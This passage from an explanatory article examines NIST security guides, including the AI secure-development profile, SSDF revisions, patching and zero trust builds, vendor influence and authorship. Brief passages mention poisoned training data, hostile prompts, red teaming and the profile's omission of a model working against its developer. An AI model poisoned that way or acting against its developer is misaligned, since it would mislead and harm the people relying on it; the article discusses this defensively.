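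Finding the bad records would not repair the model. The company might have to retrain it, which can be slow and expensive, and then test the new version. The AI guide therefore recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. It also suggests being ready to continue the work by other means, such as having the insurer's staff settle claims. The patching guide gives similar advice for emergencies.

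### Limits of the profile and a public comment

The profile covers only cybersecurity risks in development. It excludes most data management and the running of AI systems after development. For other risks, such as privacy, intellectual property and bias, it refers readers to other NIST publications.

Following the profile also does not ensure that a model behaves safely. A developer could protect the weights, check all the data and still release a model that gives dangerous advice. Some of the recommended tests might reveal this, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, but the profile has no standard for judging the results. Its examples of threats include stolen weights, poisoned data and hostile prompts, but not a model that works against its developer.

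Even within security, developers cannot easily record everything that shapes a model's final weights. They can track every version of their source code, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. Booth and colleagues ask developers to apply secure practices as far as they can and to write down what those practices do not cover.

In its *Comments on NIST SP 800-218A*, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association with more than 200 member institutions, asked for a broader document. M3AAWG proposed organising the guidance around an AI-specific life cycle. It wanted more about AI's effects on people and society, and about the use of AI tools to write software. It also asked for more detail on supply chains, because most organisations will not develop their own models.

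The final profile only partly meets these requests. It keeps the general software life cycle for consistency with the SSDF, although a footnote encourages organisations to adapt it to machine learning. It includes advice on checking models and datasets from outside suppliers before using them. It does not distinguish between AI-written and human-written code, on the assumption that developers will check all code before use. There is no clear evidence that NIST changed the text in response to M3AAWG.

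Checking all code in the same way is a sound rule for finding flaws in the finished product, but it does not help a company decide how much access to give an AI coding tool or how to supervise it. M3AAWG's request for guidance on these tools has become more urgent as developers have come to rely on them.

### Status in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. The agency had issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, so its legal basis did not depend on the order. That January, NIST (2025) said on its website that the profile supported the order. By April 13, 2026, NIST no longer mentioned the order on its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page but still presented the profile as final. NIST also said there that it knew of no SSDF profiles by other organisations.

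NIST is revising the SSDF. In Executive Order 14306, signed on June 6, 2025, Trump called for an update covering the secure development and delivery of software. NIST released the draft of version 1.2 on December 17, 2025. Souppaya is still among its authors, but Booth and colleagues made the changes. They removed the appendix on Executive Order 14028 and added two practices.

Practice PO.6 is to keep improving the development process. Developers might adopt a programming language that prevents a whole class of flaws, or check how an earlier decision not to fix a flaw has affected customers.

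Practice PS.4 is to make software updates reliable. Suppliers should test updates on systems that resemble their customers' and release them in stages, preferably letting customers choose when to install them. This complements the patching guide, which advises customers to try a patch on a few machines first. If suppliers also release in stages, a faulty update should do less damage before anyone notices.

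The draft does not bring the AI tasks into the main framework. They remain in the separate profile, which refers to version 1.1.

NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by March 31, 2026, but missed that date. Its SSDF page still listed version 1.1 as the final version in April, and its *Executive Order 14306* page still listed version 1.2 as a draft in May.

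## How were the guides made, and how much of them is his?

NIST produced Souppaya's guides in two main ways. For an SP 800 guideline, a few authors usually write a draft, invite public comments and revise it. For an SP 1800 practice guide, the NCCoE works with a group of companies on an example system. How much of a guide a reader can attribute to Souppaya depends partly on the method, since two people wrote the 2022 patching guide and 95 wrote the 2025 zero trust guide.

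### Drafting and public comment

The draft of the 2022 patching guide, SP 800-40 Revision 4, is still public, so anyone can compare it with the final text. Souppaya and Scarfone released the draft on November 17, 2021, and took comments until January 10, 2022. The final version came out on April 6, twenty weeks after the draft, compared with about ten months for the 2013 edition.

In the public draft, Souppaya and Scarfone thanked Mark Simos of Microsoft and three people at Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, for reviewing the document and contributing to its technical content. NIST also has its own review, in which five people typically read each paper, according to its instructions to authors. In the final version, Souppaya and Scarfone also thanked commenters on the draft, including BlackBerry, the National Security Agency and CISA.

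The plan of the guide survived the comments. The maintenance groups, the four kinds of plan and even the made-up figures in the table of patching times are the same in both versions. Most of the changes are small, but a few affect the advice:

- The passages on CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities are new in the final version. CISA may well have asked for them, although the acknowledgements do not link any change to a commenter.
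- Only in the final version do the authors accept that some "exceptions" are inevitable and ask organisations to review them regularly.
- The draft promised a simplified playbook for small organisations. The final version does not mention it.
- The timings for routine trials appear only in the final version.

These timings are now the guide's weakest part. NIST can shorten them only in a new revision, because under its publication rules a correction to a final document can clear up ambiguity but not change its technical substance.

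### The patching build

The companion practice guide, SP 1800-31, came out on the same day as Revision 4. In *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems*, Diamond, Kerman and colleagues (2022) describe how the NCCoE made it. NIST published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting companies to take part. Companies with suitable products signed research agreements with NIST and joined a team that designed the system, installed the products and wrote down each step. The team then checked that the system could do what they wanted, assessed its risks and matched its functions to NIST's security standards.

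Eight companies supplied products: Cisco, Eclypsium, Forescout, IBM, Lookout, Microsoft, Tenable and VMware. The team began with desktops, laptops and servers and later added mobile devices and containers. It left out industrial equipment and old systems, which are often the hardest to patch.

In one part of the system, when a computer joined the network, a Cisco product prompted Tenable's software to scan it for known flaws. Tenable's software returned a severity score for each flaw, on a scale that runs to 10. If any score was 7 or higher, the Cisco product put a quarantine tag on the computer, and a Cisco firewall used the tag to restrict the computer's access, all without staff involvement.

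This demonstration shows that products from two companies can work together to isolate a vulnerable computer, but not that the rule is a good one. The rule would cut off a spare laptop with a score of 7 just as it would an essential server, whereas Souppaya and Scarfone advise in the planning guide that organisations consider each machine's importance.

Diamond and colleagues call their system "a possible solution" and list faster repairs and fewer staff hours among its benefits. Laboratory work can show that these benefits are plausible, but measuring them would require data from organisations that had adopted the system, ideally compared with data from similar organisations that had not.

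### The zero trust builds

The zero trust guide, SP 1800-35, was made the same way on a larger scale. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems, called builds, made with products from 24 companies. The work took four years, according to Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*. The NCCoE also asked for public comments on these guides, and NIST (2024) lists five drafts of this one between August 2022 and December 2024.

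The laboratory simulated four companies, a branch office and a coffee shop with its own network. The team started with a conventional network and added zero trust features in stages, because they expected most organisations to do the same. The first three builds protected only resources on the company's premises and relied mainly on tools for managing users' identities. The next three also covered some resources in the cloud. The other 13 used further methods, such as dividing the network into small protected segments.

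Every build centres on a policy engine, the software that decides whether to allow each request for access. It checks who is asking, the condition of their device and how sensitive the resource is, and it keeps checking after the session starts. Different builds used engines from different companies, including Microsoft, Zscaler, Okta and Cisco. The guide is therefore good evidence that an organisation can build a zero trust system from products already on sale, and that no single supplier is essential.

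The 19 builds are less varied than a reader might expect. All of them include products from Mandiant, Tenable and DigiCert, while only one includes Appgate's. The team also chose products that already worked together without custom programming, so an organisation with a mix of older products that don't work together easily should expect more difficulty than the laboratory had.

Souppaya's trusted cloud and hardware-enabled security projects led to the three publications of April and May 2022.

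### The influence of vendors

A company that supplies products to the NCCoE has an interest in the result, because its products appear in a government guide with instructions for installing them. Its staff also help to write the text. The zero trust guide has 95 authors, of whom 78 worked for the companies that supplied the products. Five were from NIST, ten were from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and two were consultants.

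Vendors can also take part in a project before anything is built. Simos and Sean Sweeney, both listed as Microsoft staff in SP 1800-31, co-wrote the description of the patching project with Souppaya in 2020. Simos then contributed to the planning guide. Microsoft therefore had some influence on the project's goals as well as its tools.

Borchert and colleagues reply that the NCCoE "does not certify, validate, or endorse products or services", and that each organisation's own experts should choose what suits its systems. NIST also invites companies publicly instead of favouring particular ones. When companies in the zero trust project offered overlapping products, the team tried to show something from each, and sometimes asked the companies to settle the matter among themselves.

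This is a fair answer to the charge of endorsement, but it does not remove the influence. The guide leaves out companies that did not volunteer, however good their products are, and readers may still take a product's inclusion as a recommendation. Some of the text also reads like advertising. SP 1800-31 describes Tenable's cloud product as having "the industry's most comprehensive vulnerability coverage" and does not compare it with rival products.

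With 24 companies in the project, competition limits what any one of them can gain. The greater risk is their shared bias towards solving problems by buying more products. The practice guides are therefore more reliable on how to connect products than on whether to buy them.

The planning guide is less exposed to this bias because it recommends no products. Its advice to track software continuously could still help Tenable, whose staff contributed to the text. But the advice is sound, since an organisation cannot patch software it doesn't know it has. The guide also suggests using the inventory features already built into an organisation's equipment.

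### His main co-authors

Souppaya's most frequent co-author in the works found is Karen Scarfone, a security specialist who worked from outside NIST for most of their collaboration. She co-wrote six of eight publications from April 2022 to June 2025 that NIST's database lists under his name.

| Co-author | Affiliation | Examples of joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Karen Scarfone | Scarfone Cybersecurity, later Trusted Cyber Annex | Windows XP checklist (2008), telework (2009, 2016), patching (2013, 2022), containers (2017), SSDF (2020 to 2025) |
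| Donna Dodson | Formerly NIST | SSDF (2020 to 2025), trusted cloud guide (April 2022) |
| Michael Bartock | NIST | Trusted cloud guide and two hardware security reports (April and May 2022) |
| Alper Kerman | NIST | Patching practice guide (April 2022), zero trust guide (June 2025) |
| William Barker | Dakota Consulting | Semiconductor workshop report (February 2025), zero trust guide (June 2025) |

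The 2025 draft of the SSDF lists Karen Kent instead of Karen Scarfone, but they are the same person. Booth and colleagues give Kent's ORCID, a permanent number that identifies an author even if their name changes, as 0000-0001-6334-9486, and Borchert and colleagues give the same number for Scarfone. NIST's 2006 guide to managing computer security logs (SP 800-92) lists Karen Kent and Souppaya as its authors. This is almost certainly the same Kent, which would mean she and Souppaya were working together by 2006.

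William Barker is a different person from Elaine Barker, the first author of the crypto agility paper. In *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence* (Barker, 2018), he listed his affiliations as NIST guest researcher and Dakota Consulting, so it is not always clear whether an author was NIST staff or an outsider.

### What a byline shows

NIST's guidance reserves authorship for people, inside or outside the agency, who made a substantial contribution, and recommends thanking those who helped less. In the zero trust guide, for example, Kerman is an author while Bartock appears only in the acknowledgements. If NIST followed its guidance, Souppaya did substantial work on every guide that lists him as an author, but the listing does not show which parts he wrote or whether he agreed with everything in the guide.

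The 2025 SSDF draft lists Souppaya as an author because much of its text comes from version 1.1. Booth and colleagues state that only Booth, Ogata and Kent are responsible for the changes. By their account, the draft's two new practices are not his ideas.

The order of names in the zero trust guide means little. The title page lists the NIST authors first, in alphabetical order, which puts Souppaya fifth. NIST's publications database puts Kerman first, and its catalogue cites the guide as Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2025), with Souppaya fourth.

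### His views or NIST's positions?

The two patching guides are the most likely to reflect Souppaya's own views, because he wrote them with only one co-author, Scarfone. Commenters added to the 2022 edition without changing its main argument. In that edition, he and Scarfone also gave more weight to the danger of delaying patches than they had ten years earlier. They seem to have changed their minds, although NIST's priorities could have changed too.

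Scarfone co-wrote so many of the guides that it is hard to tell which parts are Souppaya's. The guides on patching and telework repeat the advice to prepare for trouble, for instance, but she co-wrote all of them, so the advice could have come from either writer. The publications he wrote without her don't help much. The semiconductor report, for example, mainly records what other people told NIST at a workshop.

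NIST treats the guides as its own. It tells authors that the Commerce Department seal and the NIST logo mark a document as an "official agency publication". On the title page of their 2012 draft, Souppaya and Scarfone called its contents the recommendations of NIST. Under NIST's information quality standards, even text from outsiders can count as the agency's view if NIST releases it in a way that suggests agreement.

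NIST owns the guides and stands behind their advice, but that advice can also be the sincere opinion of the person who drafted it. Souppaya probably agreed with the main argument of the patching guides, since he put his name to it twice, but it would be unsafe to attribute a particular sentence or deadline to him. The zero trust guide is much weaker evidence of his views, and shows little more than that he worked on the project and was willing to be one of its authors.
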